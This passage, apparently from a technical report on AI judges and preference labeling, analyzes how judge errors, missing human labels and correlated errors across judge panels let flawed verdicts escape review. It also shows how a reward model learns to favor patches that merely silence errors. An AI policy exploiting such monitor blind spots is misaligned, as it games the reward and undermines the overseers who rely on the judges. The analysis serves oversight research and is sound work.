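AI labels would save the engineers little work on the hard pairs. Suppose the company wants to estimate how often its new policy's patch beats the old one's, each wins about half the time, and the judge errs equally in both directions. On the checkable pairs, where the judge is right 92% of the time, the saving factor is 3.4. On the hard pairs it is 1.01, so adding AI labels to the engineers' 2,000 makes the estimate only as precise as 2,020 engineer labels would. The company therefore needs nearly as many engineer labels for the hard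 pairs as it would without the judge, and it can get them only while there are engineers who can find the flaws.

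## Cases the human labels do not cover

A human set can correct the AI judge only where it contains correct labels. The hypothetical company learned that its judge was right on 55% of the hard pairs because it had security engineers label them. If it had relied only on its own reviewers, the human set would have either omitted the hard pairs or labeled them unreliably. Fixing one of these problems can cause the other. For instance, reviewers who must label every pair will guess on the ones they can't judge.

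### Missing labels

Suppose the reviewers label a random sample of pairs but skip those they can't assess, and the AI judge matches their labels on 92% of the rest. The judge's true accuracy on the whole dataset is 84.6%, so the company would overestimate it by 7.4 points if it used the 92% figure. A larger sample with the same kind of omissions would only make the company more confident in the wrong number.

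Leaving out hard cases is common and often sensible. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset of human preferences, three to five people rated each sample. The team dropped samples whose three closest ratings still differed by more than two points, since this suggested that the task was too subjective or that annotators had missed something important. Dropping these samples makes the training data cleaner, but it also removes some of the cases where people miss things, so a judge tested on the remaining samples will probably look better than it is.

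Without further assumptions, the company knows only that the judge is right on about 73,600 checkable pairs. It could be wrong on all 20,000 hard pairs or right on all of them, so its overall accuracy lies anywhere from 73.6% to 93.6%. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) restates the economist Charles Manski's result that such limits are the tightest the data support and that the gap between them grows in proportion to the share of missing answers. Here a fifth of the answers are missing, so the gap is 20 points, and labeling more checkable pairs will not narrow it. The company might assume that the judge does at least as well as chance on hard pairs, which would raise the lower limit to 83.6%. But a judge that prefers tidy-looking patches could do worse than chance if the tidier patch usually has the flaw.

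AI labels can narrow the limits if the developer accepts another assumption. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong studied customers who leave no rating after a service chat. In their method, a language model scores every chat, rated or not. The score may be inaccurate, but among customers with the same true satisfaction and recorded characteristics, it must be unrelated to whether they left a rating. In partly simulated experiments built on real customer-service dialogues, the method narrowed the range between the limits by about 89%.

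For code patches, the same assumption would mean that the judge errs as often on pairs the reviewers skipped as on pairs they labeled. The assumption is much less plausible here than it is for customers. Reviewers skip a pair because it is hard, and it may be hard for the judge for the same reason.

This assumption cannot be tested directly from the data, so Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong add a sensitivity analysis. The developer states how strongly the odds of a missing label may depend on the AI verdict, and the limits widen as the allowed dependence grows. In the code example, the odds that a pair has no human label are 0.25 overall (20,000 to 80,000) but 1.4 where the judge is wrong (9,000 to 6,400), so the developer would have to allow for a factor of at least 5.6.

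### Why routing misses confident errors

Routing by the judge's confidence sends hard cases to people only to the extent that the judge is less confident when it is wrong. *VERDI* (2026) describes a way to extract a confidence score from a judge's reasoning. At its best threshold, the method flagged 17–23% of verdicts for human review and caught 71–88% of the errors. That is an efficient use of reviewers' time, but the other 12–29% of errors had high confidence scores and would not have been reviewed.

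A blind spot is a class of cases that the AI judge gets wrong in a consistent direction while reporting high confidence. A router that relies on that confidence sends these cases to people last, so the errors that escape review are not a random sample. If the reviewed cases are the company's only human-labeled set, it has no labels that could reveal the blind spot.

Several 2026 studies tested confidence routing with a stronger AI judge in place of the human reviewer. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favorable result. It kept the confident verdicts of Jev, a fast model that outputs only probabilities, and passed the rest to a slower reasoning model. This cost 41% as much as having GPT-6 judge everything, and accuracy was 0.9 points higher on 1,610 pairs set aside for testing. Routing worked less well on pairs with deliberately misleading style and on prose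 with no reference answer.

How well escalation works depends largely on the first judge. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), routing cases by a weak model's confidence beat sending the same number at random by only 1.5 to 5 points, far less than a perfect router would gain. With Jev as the first judge, escalating 10% of cases was enough to reach 90.7% on LLMBar, a test that includes superficially attractive wrong answers. The strongest judge alone scored 91.7%.

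A second judge can improve accuracy only if it is right where the first is wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared Jev with three inexpensive language-model judges on tasks that people had already rated. On the errors Jev was most confident about, 96% of the other judges' verdicts matched its answer, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent. Routing from Jev to these judges gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight.

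People may well make different mistakes from AI judges, so human review could do better. But a router only decides who labels a case. If reviewers are right on 60% of hard pairs, they will mislabel two in five of those they receive.

### Wrong labels

Suppose the reviewers do label the hard pairs. They are right on 60% of them, and the judge is right on 55%. How often they agree depends on whether they make the same mistakes:

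| Out of 100 hard pairs | Errors are independent | Judge is right only where people are |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 33 | 55 |
| Only people right | 27 | 5 |
| Only the judge right | 22 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 18 | 40 |
| Agreement | 51% | 95% |

The judge's accuracy is 55% in both columns. When the judge and the reviewers both get a pair wrong, they count as agreeing, because each pair has only one wrong answer. If the company knew that its reviewers were right 60% of the time, 95% agreement would put the judge's accuracy between 55% and 65%. Agreement of 51% would put it between 11% and 91%.

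Suppose the company now draws its human-labeled set at random from all 100,000 pairs, and the reviewers are always right on the checkable ones. If the judge's and reviewers' errors on hard pairs are independent, the judge appears to be 83.8% accurate, which is close to the truth. If the judge is right on hard pairs only where the reviewers are, it appears to be 92.6% accurate, a slightly worse estimate than the company would get by leaving out the hard pairs. The company cannot tell which case it is in. Corrections such as the prediction-powered estimator have the same problem because they estimate the average human label rather than the ground truth.

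Asking more annotators doesn't help if they share a bias. *JABER* (Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this for a quality-control system that can keep requesting checks of a label. In its model, an annotator, human or AI, supports a correct label with probability σ(w) and a wrong one with probability σ(−w), where σ is the logistic function and w measures how informative a check is. A shared bias of size d towards the current label changes these probabilities to σ(w + d) and σ(−w + d). With w = 1 and no bias, annotators support correct labels 73% of the time and wrong ones 27%. With d = 2, they support wrong labels 73% of the time.

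A system that ignores the bias treats every supporting vote as new evidence. Yang and colleagues proved that its confidence in a wrong label approaches 100% whenever d is greater than w. Allowing for the bias prevents false certainty but may not resolve the case. Suppose the label has a 60% initial chance of being correct, the bias has a 30% chance of being present, w = 1 and d = 2. The system's confidence in the biased wrong label then levels off at about 78%, however many checks it requests. Follow-up judgments from real judges can be similarly uninformative. On LLMBar's adversarial pairs, they supported wrong first choices 68.5% of the time and correct ones 68.8%.

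JABER estimates the chance of a shared bias together with the chance that the label is correct. When more checks of the same kind would reveal little, it can request a new label, call an arbiter, or leave the case unresolved. Yang and colleagues tested it on 40 factual claims, eight of which started with wrong labels. All the annotators were language models, and those doing the routine checks received a shared background note that could be misleading. For a claim about when *The Hobbit* came out, the note gave a date one day late, and the checking model and the relabeling model both accepted it. JABER gave the resulting wrong label a 76% chance of being correct but still called the arbiter, which looked up evidence without seeing the note and restored the right label.

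JABER finished with no errors, while the version that ignored shared bias made one. This is weak evidence for adaptive planning, because a fixed order of checks chosen with the same model of bias gave identical results at the same cost. In the *Hobbit* case, an arbiter with independent access to the truth supplied the correction. For the company's hard pairs, the security engineers may be the only such arbiters.

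### What the AI labels cannot reveal

Two results from 2026 show that AI labels alone, even in unlimited numbers, often cannot determine the judge's accuracy or bias. Statisticians say that such quantities are not identified.

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) proved in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that if the errors of a panel of judges may be related in any way, the panel's verdicts are compatible with every true rate from 0 to 100%, because the judges might all be responding to something unrelated to the truth. Assuming that good outputs receive at least as many favorable votes as bad ones doesn't help, because that still allows the two counts to be equal.

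The other result concerns a bias that developers often try to subtract, the preference for longer or more elaborate answers. The usual method adds a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(a beats b) = σ(q(a) − q(b) + c(x(a) − x(b)))

Here q is an answer's quality, x is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a terse one, and c is the judge's preference for elaboration. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that adding any number to the quality of every elaborate answer and subtracting it from c leaves every prediction unchanged. An elaborate answer that leads by one point may be one point better, or it may be no better and have gained the point for being elaborate. In 48 sets of real verdicts, collecting up to 26 times as many comparisons added no information about c.

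Software will still return a value for c, but it does so by assuming that length and quality are unrelated. When Xu and colleagues applied the correction to machine-written summaries, in which longer ones tended to be better, the share of the best summaries identified fell from 52% to 43%.

Xu and colleagues found two remedies. A developer can show the judge the same content in terse and elaborate versions, which cancels out quality and lets the developer estimate c. Or the developer can collect some trusted labels and apply the correction only if it improves agreement with them. With at least ten such labels, this rule never led to a harmful correction in 6,000 trials. Those trials drew on only 60 sets of answers, so Xu and colleagues conclude that the failure rate could still be as high as 6%.

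Paired versions can detect a bias if a developer can name the feature involved and vary it without changing the quality, as with length. They don't work for a tendency to overlook faults that appear only under heavy load, because adding or removing such a fault changes the quality. Detecting that tendency requires labels from someone who knows where the faults are.

### Assumptions that would restore the correction

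A correction based on human labels for only some cases can still work if the judge's error rates depend only on features the developer observes, such as programming language or patch length. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) gives the general conditions. Every kind of case must have some chance of being labeled, and among cases with the same features, whether a case is labeled must not depend on what its label would be. If these conditions fail, no method can guarantee an unbiased estimate without further assumptions or information. For the judge's accuracy, the second condition means that among pairs with the same features, the judge must be right as often on pairs the reviewers skip as on pairs they label.

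The correction by Lee and colleagues assumes that the judge's error rates are the same in the human set as in the outputs being scored. Suppose the new policy's patch is better in 70% of the hard pairs. A judge that is right on 55% of those pairs will prefer the new policy's patch in 52% of them. Correcting with the 92% accuracy measured on checkable pairs raises the estimate only to 52.4%, whereas using the judge's error rates on the hard pairs would recover the 70%. Chen, Lu and colleagues list error rates that vary with difficulty as an unsolved problem for such methods.

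A developer can partly test the assumption by comparing error rates across groups. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) made this comparison for judges of harmful content and found that their accuracy varied with the type of attack, the model under test and the category of harm. Fiedler recommends reporting, for each model, the share of correct answers the judge passes minus the share of wrong answers it passes, with a margin of error. A clear difference between models is a warning, but the absence of one doesn't prove that the error rates are equal. When Mistral Large judged answers to mathematics questions, two models showed no statistically clear difference on this measure. Using one set of error rates for both still gave one model a statistically clear lead of about 9 points, when the true gap was 0.3.

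To test whether the judge does worse on the pairs that reviewers skipped, the company needs expert labels for at least some of those pairs, because comparisons among reviewer-labeled pairs cannot show this. It can then compare the judge's performance on the skipped pairs with its performance on reviewer-labeled pairs that have the same features.

Another possible assumption is a limit on the judge's error rates. Suppose the judge passes at least a share a of good outputs, fails at least a share b of bad ones, and passes a share m of all outputs. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer show that the true share of good outputs, θ, then satisfies

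(m + b − 1)/b ≤ θ ≤ m/a

The judge in the earlier policy-scoring example passed 76% of outputs. If the developer knew only that it passes at least 85% of good outputs and fails at least 60% of bad ones, the policy's true score could be anywhere from 60% to 89%. (It was 80%.)

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* uses limits like these to get a single, more precise estimate. The method uses the human-labeled set to compute a range for each of the judge's error rates, then rules out values outside that range. On real data, this reduced the average squared error by up to about 9%. Grouping outputs by the judge's confidence, with separate limits for each group, reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

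Wrong limits can cause a bias that more data will not remove. Suppose 2% of outputs are harmful, and the judge flags 90% of those and 5% of the harmless ones. A developer who wrongly fixes the rate for harmless outputs at 3% will, with enough AI labels, estimate that more than 4% of outputs are harmful.

If such limits for several judges leave no possible value of θ, at least one limit is wrong. Developers can also test the limits on human labels that they did not use to set them, but these labels must come from the same population as the outputs being scored. Limits that hold on checkable pairs may fail on hard ones, so a developer relying on them for hard pairs needs some correct labels for those pairs too.

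The remaining assumption is that the human set contains some ground truth in every difficulty group. Unlike the other two, it is not about how the judge behaves, and a developer can make it true by design. The developer can count the labels in each group to see whether any group is empty, and can partly test whether the labels are right by having a second expert independently label some of the same cases.

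### How to draw the human set

The company should draw pairs at random from all 100,000, including those on which the judge is confident, and let reviewers answer "cannot judge". If it draws 4,000 pairs at $4 each, it can expect about 3,200 labels and 800 "cannot judge" answers. Those 800 answers are useful because they show that reviewers cannot judge about a fifth of the dataset. If the company forced reviewers to choose, it would get 800 unreliable labels that it could not distinguish from the others.

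Next, the engineers label a random 200 of those 800 pairs, for $30,000. Suppose they find that the judge is right on 55%. The company weights each group's accuracy by the group's share of the dataset:

0.8 × 92% + 0.2 × 55% = 84.6%

The margin of error is about 1.6 points either way, so 200 expert labels have reduced a 20-point range to about 3 points. The estimate has to weight hard pairs by their share of the dataset, because they are a fifth of the dataset but only a seventeenth of the labels. A plain average over all 3,400 labels would give 89.8%. If the engineers also answered "cannot judge" on a tenth of the hard pairs, the company would still have to allow for a 2-point range from those pairs alone.

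Two groups may be too few, so the company can divide the pairs further by features it knows in advance, such as whether a patch touches login code, how long it is, or whether the judge changes its verdict when the two patches swap places. It should then sample from every group and collect more expert labels in those where reviewers often answer "cannot judge".

Reviewers can also be wrong about what they are able to judge, so the engineers should check some of the pairs they did label. Suppose the engineers check 100 at random, for $15,000, and find no mistakes. The reviewers' error rate could still be about 3%, because at that rate the chance of 100 clean checks is 0.97^100, or about 5%. In general, n checks without an error rule out only error rates above roughly 3/n, with 95% confidence. JABER's perfect record on 40 claims is therefore compatible with an error rate of about 7%. If the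 reviewers labeled all 80,000 checkable pairs, a 3% error rate would mean 2,400 wrong labels, possibly all on the same kind of patch. Ruling out error rates above 1% would take 300 clean checks and cost $45,000.

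## Where AI judges fail and why agreement hides it

The company could avoid most of these expert fees if AI judges rarely made consistent mistakes on hard cases, or if a second AI judge caught them. Experiments since 2024 offer little evidence for either. Judges do much worse on questions they cannot answer themselves, and different judges tend to make the same mistakes. Newer judges are far more accurate, though, and some failures disappear once the judge has the right information.

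### Questions the judge cannot answer

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested AI judges on questions where correctness matters more than style. Nine analysts at a financial services company helped build BFF-Bench, a set of 160 business and finance questions with reference answers. One question asks how a two-year telephone lease affects a set of accounts. Each question took about an hour to write and check. The team added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench and collected 1,200 responses from six language models. Three people marked each response as correct, incorrect or not sure, and they counted a response as incorrect if it contained even one wrong step.

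Five of the six models then acted as judges. In the pairwise test, a judge saw one correct and one incorrect response and had to pick the correct one. Krumdick and colleagues scored the judges with Cohen's kappa, which adjusts agreement for luck:

κ = (p − c)/(1 − c)

Here p is how often the judge and the people agree, and c is how often they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives a score of 1, and chance agreement gives 0. If c is 50%, 90% agreement gives 0.8.

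The models had already tried to answer the same questions, so Krumdick and colleagues could separate the questions each judge had got right from those it had got wrong:

| Judge | Reference answer in the prompt | Kappa where the judge had answered correctly | Kappa where it had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | Its own | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o | Human-written | 0.92 | 0.83 |
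| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Human-written | 0.78 | 0.63 |

Without a reference, GPT-4o judged answers well on questions it could answer itself and poorly on the rest. Phi-4's agreement with the experts fell from 0.67 on questions it could answer to −0.08 on those it couldn't, which is no better than guessing. Human-written references recovered most of the loss. With them, Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model that answered fewer than half the finance questions correctly, could agree with the experts better than GPT-4o did without them.

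References may help judges slightly less than the results suggest. The human graders had the same references and were told to treat them as correct, so judges given a reference were applying the graders' own standard. That shared standard does not explain why judges without references did so badly on questions they could not answer. Krumdick and colleagues also dropped the 14% of responses on which the graders reached no clear verdict, so the results describe fairly clear-cut cases.

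### Reference answers instead of verdicts

These results suggest that experts should spend at least some of their time writing reference answers. A verdict applies to one response or one pair, whereas a reference answer applies to every response to the same prompt, including those the policy has not written yet. If a policy writes 64 responses to one prompt, they form 2,016 pairs. A security engineer at the hypothetical company could describe the flaw in a piece of code and what a correct fix must do, and the AI judge could use that description to evaluate all of them.

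The reference answer given to an AI judge has to be right, because a wrong one can be worse than none. Krumdick and colleagues checked the GPT-4-written references that came with their 40 MT-Bench questions and found that 15 had a wrong answer or faulty reasoning. They also tested several kinds of reference on questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. Across the five judges, kappa was 0.46 with no reference, 0.21 with one that people had deliberately made wrong, 0.69 with a human-written one, and 0.61 with a GPT-4o answer that people had verified. The verified machine-written reference was therefore nearly as good as the human-written one.

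Checking an answer takes less work than writing one, but people may approve a wrong answer because they saw it before working out their own. The University of New Hampshire's *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* describes a 2024 experiment in which people who saw a system's assessment first usually agreed with it, even when it was wrong. An engineer could guard against this by noting the main points of their own answer before reading the model's.

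Reference answers still require someone who can solve the problem. Each answer that person writes can be used to grade many responses to the same prompt, but on prompts without a reference, the judge is as unreliable as before.

### Errors the judge has no way to see

A capable judge can also miss an error because nothing in its prompt reveals it. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example from an assistant that answers questions from retrieved documents. Asked what homeowners typically pay to build an extra story, the assistant replied that the passages did not say, but one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge that saw only the answer found nothing wrong in three runs. The same judge flagged the answer once it could read the passages.

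Kumar and colleagues varied the information they gave three AI judges on seven benchmarks. One of these, LLM-AggreFact, tests whether judges can tell if a statement is faithful to its source. It was scored by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of unfaithful statements flagged and the share of faithful ones not flagged, so guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Using a more expensive judge did not make up for the missing source, even though the most expensive cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

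With only the most relevant 11% of the source, the judge found 98% as many errors as it did with the full source. But on news summaries, adding a correct reference summary next to the article undid 82% of the improvement in precision (the share of the judge's complaints that were justified). An article has many acceptable summaries, and a judge may treat a harmless difference from the reference as an error. References did help on questions with a single right answer, such as those in BFF-Bench.

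Kumar and colleagues also let a model revise its work using feedback from a judge that had not seen the instructions. The share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70%, while just telling the model to revise raised it to 87%. Hiding the whole task is an extreme test, but the drop was nearly as large when the judge saw the user's request and lacked only the detailed constraints. These measurements are more convincing than the theory behind them, which draws on the study of control systems. Of 81 predictions the team fixed in advance and tested, 32 met their targets.

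The results support a common reply to critics, that a judge with search or code execution can find what its prompt leaves out. *AJ-Bench* (2026) tests judges that can act in the same environment as the system they judge. The judge in *FrontierFinance* (2026) can search US company filings and read spreadsheets, and one version also has marking criteria from experts. Tools help when a document or a test run contradicts the error, but they are less useful for a fault that appears only under a load nobody has thought to simulate. Even when given the source, the judges on LLM-AggreFact made many mistakes.

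### Newer judges and harder questions

Judges have become much better at recognizing correct answers. *JudgeBench* (2024) contains 350 pairs of responses to difficult questions about general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The better response in each pair is the objectively correct one, even if people might prefer the other. When the benchmark came out, GPT-4o often did only slightly better than guessing, and reward models scored 59–64%, according to the survey *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025).

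In March and April 2026, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judges on JudgeBench and on MT-Bench, where the labels record which answer people preferred. Six of them scored as follows:

| Judge | Released | Agreement with people on MT-Bench | Correct on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 83.2% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 84.1% | 66.4% |
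| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 83.0% | 75.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 84.8% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 84.9% | 96.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 83.6% | 81.2% |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro might have done better still, since Norman and colleagues switched off their built-in reasoning.

Across these six judges, agreement with people barely changed while accuracy on hard questions rose by almost 30 points. A developer who had checked them only against human preferences would have thought them about equally good. Llama 3.3 70B's kappa ranked fifth among the 21 judges on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench.

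Norman and colleagues put more weight on a comparison on MT-Bench, where kappa was 34 to 41 points lower than raw agreement, a gap they attribute to chance. Chance can explain only part of it. If a judge matched people a third of the time by luck, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78, but the measured values were around 0.5. The raw figure excludes pairs that people called a tie, which probably accounts for much of the remaining gap.

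The progress on JudgeBench weakens any argument that relies on GPT-4o's failures, but it does not show that judges no longer have blind spots. The questions come from existing datasets with known answers, and the best judges can presumably now solve most of them, so high scores are to be expected given the findings of Krumdick and colleagues. Gemini 3.1 Pro got only about 13 pairs wrong, too few to say much about where it fails. The cases that matter for oversight are those that today's judges cannot solve, and as policies improve, they will be trained on more such cases.

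A judge can sometimes recognize a good solution to a problem it can't solve. A completed sudoku, for example, is easy to check. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, acknowledge that AI supervision has shown promise on tasks that are easier to check than to solve. The finance questions seem less suited to this, because checking a calculation often means redoing it. On questions they had answered wrongly, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B still beat chance as judges, with kappas of 0.30 and 0.39, but not by enough to be trustworthy.

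If the company's judge has tools for running code, its verdict that a program has a security flaw can become quite reliable, because it can write an attack that exploits the flaw and run it to confirm that it works. A verdict of "safe" remains doubtful even with these tools, because the judge may have missed a flaw.

### Different judges, same mistakes

Developers often try to catch a judge's errors by asking it again or by adding more judges. Asking again reveals only random errors. In tests by Norman and colleagues, the small model Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts from one run to the next, yet was strongly biased towards responses in one position.

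Adding other judges helps if they make different errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second collection of 349 models and questions with mostly ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

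Models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and might mislead people too. The cause makes little difference to a developer who relies on disagreement to expose errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) found the same problem. When models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4%, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

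Raw agreement is a poor measure of shared errors, because two accurate models will agree on most questions simply by being right. Goel and colleagues designed a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement) to correct for this. It has the same form as kappa:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

The observed agreement is the chance that the two models would give the same answer if each picked an option according to its own stated probabilities. This treats a 51–49 split and a 49–51 split as nearly the same opinion. The expected agreement is what two models of the same accuracy would reach if their errors were unrelated. For two models that are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions, it is

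0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.653

The second term is the chance that both are wrong and pick the same one of the three wrong options. If these models actually agree 90% of the time, CAPA is (0.9 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.71. A value of 0 would mean their errors overlap no more than chance predicts.

Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key, and used CAPA to measure how similar each judge was to each model. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for each model's accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller Qwen model was right less often on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41% against 51%). A judge can therefore favor the policy even when the two are different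 models.

They next trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The larger model gained more when the two models' errors differed more, since the labels could then contain information it lacked. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the accuracy gap between the models. If that holds for reward models, an AI judge that closely resembles the policy will both score it leniently and improve it less through training.

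Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Differences in question difficulty explained little of this. The finding is a correlation. The models also date from early 2025 or before, so the trend may not have continued. If it has, better judges will make fewer errors but be worse at catching each other's.

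### Nine judges with two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much a panel of judges loses because of shared errors. Nine models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct. For k judges, the number of independent votes that the panel is worth is

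k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Unrelated errors give φ = 0 and k votes, and identical errors give φ = 1 and a single vote. The measured φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.18 votes. With the same correlation, no number of extra judges could raise this above about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. If the judges' errors had been independent apart from the shared effect of item difficulty, the panel would have reached about 94%. Picking one judge per developer did not help, since the most strongly correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

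People often disagree about these sentences, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. But the panel was worth only 2.67 votes on items where at least 80% of people gave the same label, and 1.99 on RewardBench, where the correct answers are fixed.

The panel was more reliable when it was unanimous. All nine judges gave the same verdict on 319 items, and 29 of those verdicts (9.1%) were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, only about 0.02% of unanimous verdicts would have been wrong. On the other 681 items, the majority was wrong 37% of the time. If a developer sent every split verdict to human reviewers, the reviewers would check about two-thirds of the items and see about nine-tenths of the panel's errors, but they would never see the 29 unanimous ones. A pipeline like Skywork's, which keeps some labels because several models agree on them, will let errors of this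 kind through.

High agreement between AI judges doesn't prove that their marks are right. *Magis-Bench* (2026) used four leading models to mark answers to written exams for prospective Brazilian judges, and their rankings of 23 models were almost identical (0.984, where 1 is perfect agreement). The four also gave near-perfect marks to answers written with access to the official marking criteria. This shows that they can recognize excellent work, but not that they can spot a legal mistake in a plausible answer. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports that an AI grader's marks on a Polish legal exam differed substantially from those of the human examiners. The two results don't contradict each other, because the models and exams were different, but only the Polish study compares the AI marks with an outside standard.

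A few correct labels can reduce error more than many extra judges. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET, a centre at the National University of Singapore, describes a way to use five human-labeled datasets to correct each judge's bias. With this correction, the largest error in estimating a model's quality was 1.2%, half that of the best combination of 14 judges.

### What to measure

A developer should report the judge's accuracy separately for easy and hard cases. One way to separate them, based on the work of Krumdick and colleagues, is to have the judge attempt a sample of problems before it sees any responses, and have experts mark its solutions. The developer then compares how accurately the judge grades responses to problems it got right and problems it got wrong. If its accuracy is 95% on the former and 60% on the latter, the average is a poor guide to how the judge will do once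 the policy moves on to harder work.

Within each group, the developer should record how often the judge passes bad responses and how often it fails good ones, because a judge with tools may make one of these errors much more often than the other.

To find out whether a second judge would catch the first one's errors, the developer needs to know how often both are wrong on the same case. Raw agreement can point in the wrong direction. Suppose the hypothetical company adds a second judge that is exactly as accurate as the first. On checkable pairs their errors are unrelated, and on hard pairs they mostly coincide:

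| | Checkable pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each judge | 92% | 55% |
| Both right | 84.6% | 50% |
| Only one right | 14.7% | 10% |
| Both wrong | 0.6% | 40% |
| Agreement | 85% | 90% |
| Correlation between errors (φ) | 0 | 0.80 |
| Shared verdicts that are wrong | 0.8% | 44% |

The judges agree more often on the hard pairs, where nearly half of their shared verdicts are wrong. Under Kohli's formula, the two judges count as two votes on the checkable pairs and 1.1 votes on the hard ones.

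The company can calculate only the top-level agreement figure without correct answers. It can calculate the other figures for hard pairs from the 200 that its security engineers labeled, and Kohli found that estimates of a panel's effective votes stabilized at about that number of items. Testing a second judge on those pairs would cost the company almost nothing, because it has already paid the engineers.

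The company can use the same labels to check whether the judge shares the policy's errors, by comparing how often the judge passes bad patches from the policy with how often it passes equally bad ones from an unrelated model. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges passed their own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers. The company should repeat the comparison whenever it replaces the judge, particularly if the new judge and the policy come from the same base model.

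## How wrong labels pass into the reward model and the policy

A wrong label that the company's checks miss goes into the training data, where the loss treats it like any other label. How much harm it does depends largely on whether the other wrong labels err in the same direction. Scattered errors make the reward model less certain, while consistent errors change what it rewards, so the policy learns to produce more of whatever the judge wrongly favored.

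### Random errors

Suppose careful experts would prefer patch a to patch b 90% of the time, but some fault in the labeling process flips 20% of the labels at random. The share of labels that favor a is then

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

In the Bradley–Terry formula, a 90% preference is a lead of 2.2 points and a 74% preference is a lead of about 1. The reward model understates a's lead but still ranks it first. More generally, if random errors flip a share e of the labels, a true preference p appears in the labels as e + (1 − 2e)p. If e is below one half, this is above 50% whenever p is. More labels help by bringing the estimate closer to 74%, but the company would need about six times as many as with error-free labels to be equally sure which patch is better.

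Policies can tolerate a lot of random error too. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards and concluded that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. In one of those studies, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were right. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped 30%.

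### Consistent errors

Suppose the judge favors patches that silence an error message without fixing the underlying fault, and picks a real fix over such a patch only 30% of the time. A reward model fitted to these labels scores the silencing patch about 0.85 points higher than the real fix. Nothing in the data marks this preference as a mistake, so the reward model learns it as part of what makes a patch good. Collecting more AI labels makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct it. With 100 labels, the silencing patch's win rate is 70%, give or take 9 percentage points, and with 100,000 the margin shrinks to 0.3 percentage points.

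Adding a few human labels may not be enough. Suppose the dataset contains 2,000 labels on pairs of this kind, and people supplied 5% of them and are right 95% of the time:

| | Labels | Favor the real fix | Favor the silencing patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| AI | 1,900 | 570 | 1,330 |
| All | 2,000 | 665 | 1,335 |

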